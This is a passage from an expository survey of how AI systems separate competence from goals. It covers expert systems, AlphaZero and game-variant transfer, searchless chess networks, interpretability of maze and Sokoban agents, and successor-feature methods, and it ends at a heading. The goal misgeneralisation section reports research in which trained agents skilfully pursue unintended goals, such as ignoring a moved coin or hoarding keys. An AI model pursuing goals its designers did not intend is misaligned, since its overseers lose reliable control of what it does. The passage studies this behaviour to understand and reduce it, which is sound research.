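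Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, criticised the plan in 1991. He argued that what a representation means depends partly on its context and on how a system uses it, while Lenat and Feigenbaum treated meaning as largely independent of use. His objection resembles the interaction problem in medical systems. If Smith was right, nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge before deciding how it will be used. Cyc's applications suggest that people can reuse at least some of the knowledge, but they do not show that the original statements were sufficient for a new use.

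The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos considered Cyc a failure because it always needed more hand-written knowledge and could not develop by itself. Rich Sutton made a similar complaint about AI research in general in *The Bitter Lesson*. Domingos's objection concerns how Cyc acquired its knowledge. A system that learned the same facts from text might avoid the problem, and its knowledge could be just as independent of any one goal.

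### Why expert systems declined

The knowledge in expert systems also took a lot of work to maintain. R1, which Digital renamed XCON, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and roughly half of them changed every year as the company introduced new products. Digital thought the system was valuable enough to justify the work, but a firm with a smaller problem might not have.

XCON's goal of turning an order into a complete, working computer hardly changed during this time. Its rules went out of date because the components changed, so the expense came mainly from keeping its domain knowledge current. A planner would also have needed new descriptions of the components, but it could have computed how each change affected its search. XCON's maintainers had to find and revise the affected rules themselves.

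Acquiring the first set of rules was also slow, as DENDRAL's builders had found. Feigenbaum considered this process the bottleneck in building expert systems. Programs that learned from data became more attractive as data and computing power got cheaper.

Some expert systems were abandoned even though they worked. In 1995 Grandon Gill, who studied business information systems, followed up expert systems that companies had built in the 1980s and found that only about a third were still in active use. The reasons were mostly organisational. Some users had never accepted the systems, some firms could not keep the developers who understood them well enough to maintain them, and others had changed their priorities.

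Expert systems were also unreliable outside their narrow range. Lenat often pointed out that if you described a rusty old car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, it might diagnose the car with measles. The program's builders had assumed that every case would be a human patient, so they hadn't included the knowledge it needed to reject a car. General planners have a similar limitation, despite their flexibility about goals. If the van gets a flat tyre and the domain file contains no action for changing one, the planner can't find a plan that repairs it, however long it searches.

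## Game-playing programs: one learning method, separate knowledge for each game

People wrote most of the knowledge in expert systems and Cyc by hand. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, instead learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules of each game but no human games or advice about strategy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero was playing all three games at a superhuman level within 24 hours. It won 100-game matches against the chess program Stockfish (28 wins, 72 draws), the shogi program Elmo (90 wins, 8 losses) and an earlier DeepMind Go program (60 wins, 40 losses).

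### A search guided by a network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network produces a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the expected result of the game (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win).

The procedure, *Monte Carlo tree search*, uses these outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations:

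1. Start from the current position and follow moves down the tree, favouring those with a high average value, a high policy probability or few earlier visits.
2. On reaching a new position, run the network on it. If the game has ended there, use the actual result under the rules instead.
3. Pass the value back up the tree and update the average for each move along the path.

In a match, AlphaZero plays the move that received the most visits.

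The network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, are random at first, and so is its play. Training adjusts the weights to bring the value closer to the results of finished games and the policy closer to the search's visit counts. The search usually finds better moves than the policy would alone, so training the policy to match it improves the policy, which improves the next search.

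AlphaZero's search and learning procedure are general. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of random exploration, and programmers supplied only the rules and a way to encode the board and moves. But the team trained a separate network for each game, which took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the practice games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. AlphaZero's learning method is a counterexample to any strict trade-off between generality and power, but each network it produces plays only one game well.

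### When winning becomes losing

Suppose the rules of chess stay the same, except that the player who gets checkmated wins. A programmer can reverse the scoring of finished games without changing the search procedure. Simulations that reach checkmate will then record the right result, but everywhere else the search relies on the network, whose outputs still reflect the old goal.

Reversing the sign of the value wouldn't solve this. The value estimates the outcome when both players try to give checkmate, but in the new game both try to receive it. A player with an extra queen usually wins at ordinary chess, so the reversed value would treat the queen as a handicap. But in chess puzzles called selfmates, White has to force an unwilling Black to give checkmate, and often needs powerful pieces to do so. An extra queen may therefore help under either goal, and the program would have to play new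 games to learn when it does.

The old policy causes a further problem because it influences which moves the search examines. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for the Go program KataGo, each simulation follows the move with the highest

*V* + 1.1 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *V* is the move's average value, *P* is its policy probability, *N* is the number of simulations that have continued from the position, and *n* is the number that have used this move. After 400 simulations, a move with a probability of 50 percent and 200 visits gets a bonus of about 0.055 on top of its value. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 percent gets 0.022. The search will keep ignoring the untried move unless its estimated value is higher, even if it is the best move under the new goal.

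*Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) tested a reversal of this kind in Hex. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. In misère Hex, the player who makes the connection loses. Soemers and colleagues trained one network on each game for 20 hours, then had each play the other game against the network trained on it. Both sides used 800 simulations per move and the correct rules for the game being played. Neither network won any of the 300 matches it played at the unfamiliar game.

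They then trained the transferred networks on the new game for 20 more hours. The table shows how often these networks beat an opponent trained for 20 hours on the new game alone. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal connections, and minishogi is shogi on a smaller board.

| First game | New game | Wins before more training | Wins after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
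| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |
| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 13×13 | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 40% |
| Minishogi | Shogi | 97% | 87% |

A score of zero before retraining is weak evidence that the change of goal caused the losses. The 13×13 Hex network also lost every game on the 11×11 board, where the goal was the same, and a random player would probably have lost every game too.

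The results after retraining are more informative. The Hex network won 98 percent of its misère games, which suggests that much of what it had learned was useful for the opposite goal. It had trained for twice as long as its opponent, but so had the network that moved from misère to ordinary Hex, which won only 45 percent. When Soemers and colleagues also reset the last layers before the policy and value outputs, the retrained Hex network still won 93 percent of its misère games. So the useful knowledge was probably in the earlier layers, which process the position. A player needs to see which stones can be connected, whether the aim is to connect them or to avoid connecting them.

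Earlier training could also do lasting harm. The network trained on Diagonal Hex still lost every game of Hex on the 13×13 board after 20 hours of practice. Soemers and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the network's value estimates start out badly wrong.

### Nine new versions of chess

Some changes of goal are much milder. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) tried nine changes to the rules of chess and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each one. Only one changed how a finished game is scored. It made stalemate, in which a player is not in check but has no legal move, a win for the other side instead of a draw. The others changed which moves were legal, for example by letting pawns move sideways.

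Comparing the trained networks shows how much each rule change affected good play. The ordinary chess network's typical openings, ten moves by each side, were about 13 times less likely under the stalemate network's policy and about 33 billion times less likely under the policy of the network trained with pawns that can move sideways. Tomašev and colleagues also used the results of 10,000 games per variant to estimate each piece's value.

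| Variant | Knight, in pawns | Rook, in pawns | Queen, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, judged that the stalemate rule mainly affected certain endgames. A position good for forcing checkmate is usually good for forcing stalemate too, so most of the old knowledge would probably still be useful. The size of the loss therefore depends on how much a new goal changes which positions are good. This evidence is indirect because Tomašev and colleagues didn't test a network trained on one variant in another.

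### KataGo: one network for many settings

In Go, White moves second and receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate. If Black leads by 7 points on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 and loses with 7.5. DeepMind trained the value network of AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, only for a komi of 7.5. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) reports that people often used networks trained this way in games with a komi of 6.5, even though the winner could be different.

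Wu avoided this problem in KataGo by making the komi one of the network's inputs, along with the rules on repeated positions and on moves that capture a player's own stones. He varied these settings during training and used boards from 9×9 to 19×19. The komi was usually close to 7, but 5 percent of games drew it from a much wider range. Another 5 percent were handicap games, in which Black got up to three free moves. Because KataGo has trained with many komi values, a new one is not a new goal for it, as it was for AlphaGo's value network. A user can therefore change the komi and the other settings without retraining the network.

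KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board. Its search rewards both winning and a better score, and a separate number sets the balance between them. Part of the goal is therefore outside the network, where a programmer can change it directly.

Wu thought that varying the games had only a limited effect on how quickly KataGo learned, and KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a leading AlphaZero-style program, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. But Wu's matches against other programs used a full-sized board and a komi of 7.5, so they don't show how strong KataGo was under other settings. There is also no setting for telling the network that the player with fewer points wins.

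### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) removed the search. They took positions from 10 million online games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 8,864 days to compute. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores each legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies.

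The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates was rated 2713. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91 percent. Almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data, so the network could not simply have memorised its moves.

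This is close to a pure amortised solution, in which Stockfish did the searching beforehand. Every training estimate is of the chance of winning at ordinary chess, so a new win condition would require new estimates from a program that could already play the new game. The estimates also leave out how far away a forced checkmate is, which mattered little for choosing good moves, because every forced checkmate counted as a 100 percent chance of winning. In completely won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any, and Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among the network's best moves.

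In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network and tested it on unusual positions. In ordinary test positions, all its moves were legal and 56 percent matched Stockfish's first choice. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent were still legal but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice. The network's ability to make legal moves therefore held up much better than its ability to choose good ones, even though the goal was still checkmate.

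Mészáros and colleagues also used a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because its programmers built in checkmate as the goal, so the researchers used a version designed for chess variants. A program that searches can also be hard to adapt to a new goal if the goal is built in rather than given as a separate input.

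Newer networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network that reaches grandmaster level using only its policy. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a network that learned to predict both the next move and later ones was 542 Elo points stronger than a comparison program that used 100 simulations per move. A network can therefore provide some of the benefit of looking ahead without a separate search.

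Explicit search can still add a lot. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for a network's policy alone and 3,251 for the same network with 100,000 searches per move. The gains diminished as search increased, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

Skill at one chess task doesn't guarantee skill at another. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), one form of further training raised the puzzle accuracy of a chess network that plays without search to 94.9 percent, but didn't make it better at winning games. A network tuned specifically on puzzles became much worse at playing.

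### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers build in their own knowledge because it helps during a typical project, when the available computing power hardly changes. Over a longer period, computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it perform better. One of Sutton's examples is Deep Blue, which used massive search to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

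Deep Blue is an imperfect example because it also contained a lot of human knowledge. Silver and colleagues say that programs like it judged positions by features that grandmasters had devised, such as king safety. AlphaZero fits Sutton's argument better because it replaced those features with a trained network. Stockfish has since also adopted a network to judge positions, but it kept its specialised search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652, compared with 3444 for Leela. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions of Leela with a newer network have nevertheless won several top tournaments that included Stockfish.

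Hand-written knowledge can still save computation. When Wu removed KataGo's Go-specific inputs and shortcuts, such as markers for stones that an opponent could capture by a forced sequence, the program took about 1.55 times as long to train to the same strength. This result is compatible with Sutton's argument, which is about what works best in the long run.

AlphaZero used a general learning method, but it still needed knowledge of chess to play well. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so it had to be far more selective, and it used the knowledge in its network to choose which positions to examine. Lenat and Feigenbaum's principle that high performance depends on domain knowledge still applies to AlphaZero, although no expert wrote that knowledge down.

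Automatic learning makes it easier to replace knowledge when the goal changes. With enough processors, a new win condition at chess might require another nine hours of training. But AlphaZero played 44 million practice games in its nine hours of chess training, which was possible because a computer can simulate chess exactly and losing a game harms nobody. A program that had to learn a new goal by treating patients could not practise this way.

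## Agents in mazes that pursue the wrong goal skilfully

In the Hex and chess experiments, researchers changed the goal on purpose to see what the program would lose. An agent can also end up with a goal its designers never intended, even when they used the right reward throughout. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent does what its designers want during training, but under new conditions it skilfully pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguished goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible under the new conditions.

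In these cases the agent remains competent even though it doesn't pursue the intended goal, which looks like evidence that competence and goal are separable. The strength of that evidence depends on what the agent learned instead.

### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

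They then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. An agent that couldn't see the coin would still run into it sometimes by accident. This agent missed it less often than such an agent would have, so the coin may have slightly attracted it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, cautions against reading much into a small edge. Its standard agent had an edge of 3.63 percent, which could have come simply from learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

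Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels was enough to make agents much better at going for it in the test, and a larger share helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got a similar result by spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

Nearly the same training can therefore produce a skilful agent with either goal. This is evidence for design-time separability, at least for two goals that require almost the same skills. It provides little evidence about runtime separability, because nobody could tell the finished agent to fetch the coin.

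### Why training can miss the difference

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that helps explain why a few levels matter so much. Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and pursuing the wrong goal lowers its score on only a fraction *α* of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then has an average score at most *α* below the best possible, or at most 0.01 points below if *α* is 1 percent. If training stops once an agent's average is within *ε* of the best, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

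The theorem shows only that this can happen. Langosco and colleagues expect it to happen when the wrong goal is easier to learn, perhaps because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a remedy based on *regret*, the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An adversary keeps choosing the levels with the largest gap. If the agent runs to a corner instead of a piece of cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to follow the cheese. They proved that an agent within *ε* of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best score on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. For the remedy to work, designers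 must also be able to generate the revealing levels and reward the right behaviour in them.

### A goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have learned a different goal, or only a habit, such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way". If it learned only a habit, its skill is weaker evidence about whether competence can serve different goals, because it has no separate goal to replace. Suitable changes to a level can help distinguish the two possibilities.

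| Change to the level | Habit of going right | Goal of getting as far right as possible | Goal of reaching the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the middle | Runs past it | Runs past it | Runs past it |
| End wall that the agent can walk through | Keeps going | Keeps going | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Route to the right that starts with a long detour to the left | Gets stuck | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

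The original test is the one in the first row, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Langosco and colleagues also ran the test in the second row. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, which is strong evidence that the wall was not its goal.

In the same experiment, the agent's policy did not match its critic, the value function from which the policy learns during training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly expected the agent to stay at the wall.

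The third row requires detours, which are common in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. An agent that only moved up or right would get stuck in dead ends, so this one had learned something more flexible than a preferred direction.

In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, but only opening chests earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the corner of the screen. It's natural to say this agent had a goal of collecting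 keys, but a learned attraction to anything that looks like a key would explain its behaviour equally well.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal. Their method compares how well two hypotheses predict the agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is a "device" following a fixed rule. On simulated paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of more than 0.999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered at random. But the devices' only input was the type of square in front of them, so the method could misclassify an agent following a more complex rule as pursuing a goal.

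### What remains after a second goal

If an agent has a goal, its choices should also be consistent when it meets unfamiliar options. Brown and Young (2026) tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* with 108 agents that had learned to reach objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in small mazes. Each training maze contained one object. Brown and Young then put the agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

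The researchers gave every object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in pairs that were not used to calculate the scores. The predictions were correct 89.73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects, although training had never required them to choose.

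The agents' preferences were hard to guess from the reward alone. Colour generally influenced their choices more than shape. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

Most of Brown and Young's agents had trained on one object and then on another, so the experiment tests retargeting by further training. In the two-object mazes, these agents still favoured features of their first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the second goal's new feature less. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross would tend to value crosses less than if its first goal had been a black diamond. A developer who checked such an agent only on its new task could easily miss the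 old preference.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Another way to retarget an agent is to find the part of its network that represents the goal and change it directly. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a 3.5-million-parameter maze network from Langosco and colleagues. During the network's training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right of the maze.

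They first looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner and the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Predictions of whether it would, based on three distances, were right 82.4 percent of the time. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, and the straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the walking distance. Straight-line distance is irrelevant to the best route because the agent can't walk through walls, so its effect looks like a response to seeing cheese close by.

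Mini and colleagues next examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an image of the maze. Halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. By inspecting them, they found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To check that these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour largely, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

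They could then redirect the agent without retraining it. When they set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value, the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

This control had limits. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and measured how likely the agent was to take the correct next step. The probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.695 at every step, an agent would complete fewer than 3 percent of ten-step routes without an error, although it could still recover from an error and arrive later. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking the cheese.

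Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, the subtraction had the same effect as hiding the cheese. This suggests that their edits changed where the network registered cheese, or whether it registered any, but not its tendency to approach cheese. An edit that made the agent avoid cheese while still finding its way around the maze would be better evidence that its goal was separable from its ability to navigate.

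### Plans that nobody programmed

The maze network could have been reacting to what it saw without planning ahead. Sokoban is a better test of planning because the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of network called DRC plays it well. It repeats its computation several times before each move, and it learned from rewards alone, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

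Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network had a representation that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. It also paced in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used simple classifiers called probes to locate the plans. For each square, one probe used the network's activations to predict which way the player would next push a box off it, if at all. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The probes had only 160 parameters and did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations, so the network must have done most of the computation needed for the predictions.

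The network built these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the player's way to another box. Within a few rounds of computation, it replaced this plan with a longer route. The plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five moves.

To find out whether the plans controlled behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to remove the short route from the plan and encourage the first step of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. The ranges cover the results of editing each of the network's three layers.

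| Route that the edit changed | Edits based on the probes | Random edits |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They could read the plan directly from 59 of the network's 96 channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

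The network's weights extend each route one square at a time in the direction of travel. They encode where a box will be after a push, so they contain part of a world model. When a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which allows another to grow. If there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks of the same design, but they could not explain some things, such as how the network determines when to switch between boxes.

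### Can this planner serve another goal?

The Sokoban planner is partly separate from its goal. Some channels mainly record where the targets are, and the planner extends routes from whatever targets it finds. It could handle five or six boxes, although it had trained with four. It also formed plans in levels with no player to carry them out. When Bush and colleagues added a wall in the middle of a level, it found another route, though it did not always use the opening when they removed one.

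Taufeeque and colleagues also got the network to plan on some larger boards without retraining it. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and on large boards the values that represented a route faded before the route was complete. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let it solve some levels of up to 40×40 squares. Larger multipliers could make the plans chaotic.

But the network used all of this only to push boxes onto targets. Every level has its own arrangement of targets, so a new arrangement is another instance of the problem the network trained on. Someone could perhaps get a box to a particular place by drawing a target there, but they couldn't use targets to make the player visit every square, because the planner builds its routes between boxes and targets.

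Part of the goal is also built into the planner. The network lost 0.1 points for each step in training, which favoured short routes, and it usually takes them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target first, not because the network gives longer routes a lower value. They started the network with two partly complete routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. It chose the longer route when each had two squares left to fill in, but the shorter route when the longer one had three left and the shorter one two.

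Unlike the city map, the Sokoban network has no list of costs to replace. To make it prefer a different kind of route, an engineer would have to change how its plans grow, which could affect how well it plans. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed retargeting an AI system's internal search, which would be much easier if training separated the search from its goal more cleanly than it did here.

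## Agents built to accept new goals

Unlike the Sokoban network, some reinforcement-learning agents take the reward as an input, so a user can give a trained agent a new reward without retraining it. Researchers call the most general of these agents *behavioural foundation models*. According to *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), such a model trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then immediately produce a nearly optimal policy for any reward in a broad family. Because the environment stays the same, experiments with these agents test retargeting, not transfer to a new domain.

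An agent built to accept new goals can't use a value function like AlphaZero's, which is tied to one win condition. It has to learn what its actions lead to, and score those results only after someone supplies a reward.

### Successor features

The value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* *γ* between 0 and 1.

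Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts. A list of features, *φ*, describes what happens at each step, such as which objects the agent picks up. A list of weights, *w*, describes the goal by giving each feature a price. The reward for a step is each feature times its weight, added up:

*r* = *φ* · *w*

The weights are the same at every step, so they come outside the sum of future rewards:

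*Q* = (*φ*<sub>1</sub> + *γφ*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*²*φ*<sub>3</sub> + …) · *w* = *ψ* · *w*

Here *Q* is the value and *ψ* is the expected discounted total of each feature, which Barreto and colleagues call the policy's *successor features*. *ψ* depends on the environment and the policy but not on the goal. The agent evaluates an old policy on a new goal by multiplying *ψ* by the new weights. One of their examples is a firm whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods, which are the weights, vary.

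Suppose a household robot has two features, bread and flowers, and two stored policies. Policy A, which it learned for fetching bread, has *ψ* = (0.9, 0.1). Policy B, which it learned for fetching flowers, has *ψ* = (0.2, 0.8).

| Goal | Weights | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring bread | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Bring flowers | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | B |
| Bring neither | (−1, −1) | −1.0 | −1.0 | No preference |

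The robot can switch from bread to flowers immediately. But if its owner wants neither, each trip scores −1.0. Staying at home would score 0, but the robot never learned to do that.

The full method chooses one action at a time rather than a whole trip. At every step, the agent scores each possible action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They proved that, if the estimates are accurate, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy, and it can also be better. Suppose the robot knows what would follow if it waited for one step and then went on trip A. With a discount factor of 0.9, delaying the trip changes its score from −1.0 to −0.9. The robot therefore waits, faces the same choice again and keeps waiting, which is the right behaviour even though neither policy contained it.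 This requires an accurate estimate for waiting, an action that neither policy takes, so a robot that has only practised the two trips will set out on one of them.

A second theorem limits how much the agent can lose on a new goal. If the features never exceed a length of 1, the limit is 2/(1 − *γ*) times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent trained on, plus an allowance for errors in its estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 20. The weights (−1, −1) are about 2.24 from the nearest trained ones, so the limit is about 45. The theorem is useful for goals that resemble old ones, but the limit is uninformative here because no two policies could differ by more than about 28 under this reward.

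No choice of weights for bread and flowers can express a reward for fish. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees are possible even for rewards that the features can't express, but the robot's stored totals contain no information about which trip would bring home a fish.

In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal region, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and set different rewards for three classes of object. An agent using successor features earned more than twice as much reward per task as one that reused old policies by another method, and that agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four target positions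 also got better at reaching eight others. But the researchers had given it a feature for each of the 12 targets, so they had already allowed for the eight it wasn't trained on.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, removed the need for a person to list the features. They started from a table, *M*, that gives how much discounted time a policy will spend on each action in each state, for every possible starting point. If *r* lists the reward for every action in every state, the policy's value is *Q* = *Mr*. The same table works for any reward, but in the city with 10,000 junctions and four roads from each, it would have 1.6 billion entries for every policy.

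Touati and Ollivier therefore trained a network to compress *M* into two lists of *d* numbers. The forward list, *F*, describes where the agent is heading from its present state. The backward list, *B*, describes how it can reach a given state. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the corresponding entry in *M*. A third list, *z*, identifies both a goal and the policy for it. The method works as follows:

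1. The agent explores without any reward. It learns *F* and *B* for many random values of *z*, and in each case its policy is to take the action with the highest *F* · *z*.
2. When a user supplies a reward function, the system applies it to a sample of states and actions from training. It multiplies each reward by the corresponding *B* and averages the results to get *z*.
3. The agent follows the policy for that *z*, with no further training or planning.

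If *F* and *B* are exact, the value of this policy under the new reward is *F* · *z*. The policy already picks the action with the highest *F* · *z*, so changing the action at any step would not improve it, and the policy is optimal. The network therefore contains a solution, learned in advance, for a whole family of goals.

Users can also combine goals. To send the agent to one place while keeping it away from another, they subtract a multiple of the second place's *B* from the first's. To send it to the nearer of two places, they add the two places' *B* lists. Touati and Ollivier's agent handled both kinds of goal in mazes and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, although it had not been trained on either. At simply reaching places, it matched methods trained for that purpose. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, however, they had based *B* only on the agent's position, so it could not represent a reward that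 depended on how many dots were left.

Compression also loses detail about the goal. With *d* = 25, an agent in a small maze often stopped right next to its target. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach proved that an exact representation needs *d* to be at least the number of combinations of state and action, which is 40,000 for the city. With any smaller *d*, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. In a continuous world, no finite *d* gives an exact representation.

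Zheng and colleagues also found that training may not converge, because the policies depend on *F* and *F* depends on the policies. Their simpler version learns the representation for one fixed policy, then improves that policy once for each new reward. This does not guarantee an optimal policy for every reward, but it performed 24 percent better on average across ten simulated control domains.

### A humanoid and 45 rewards

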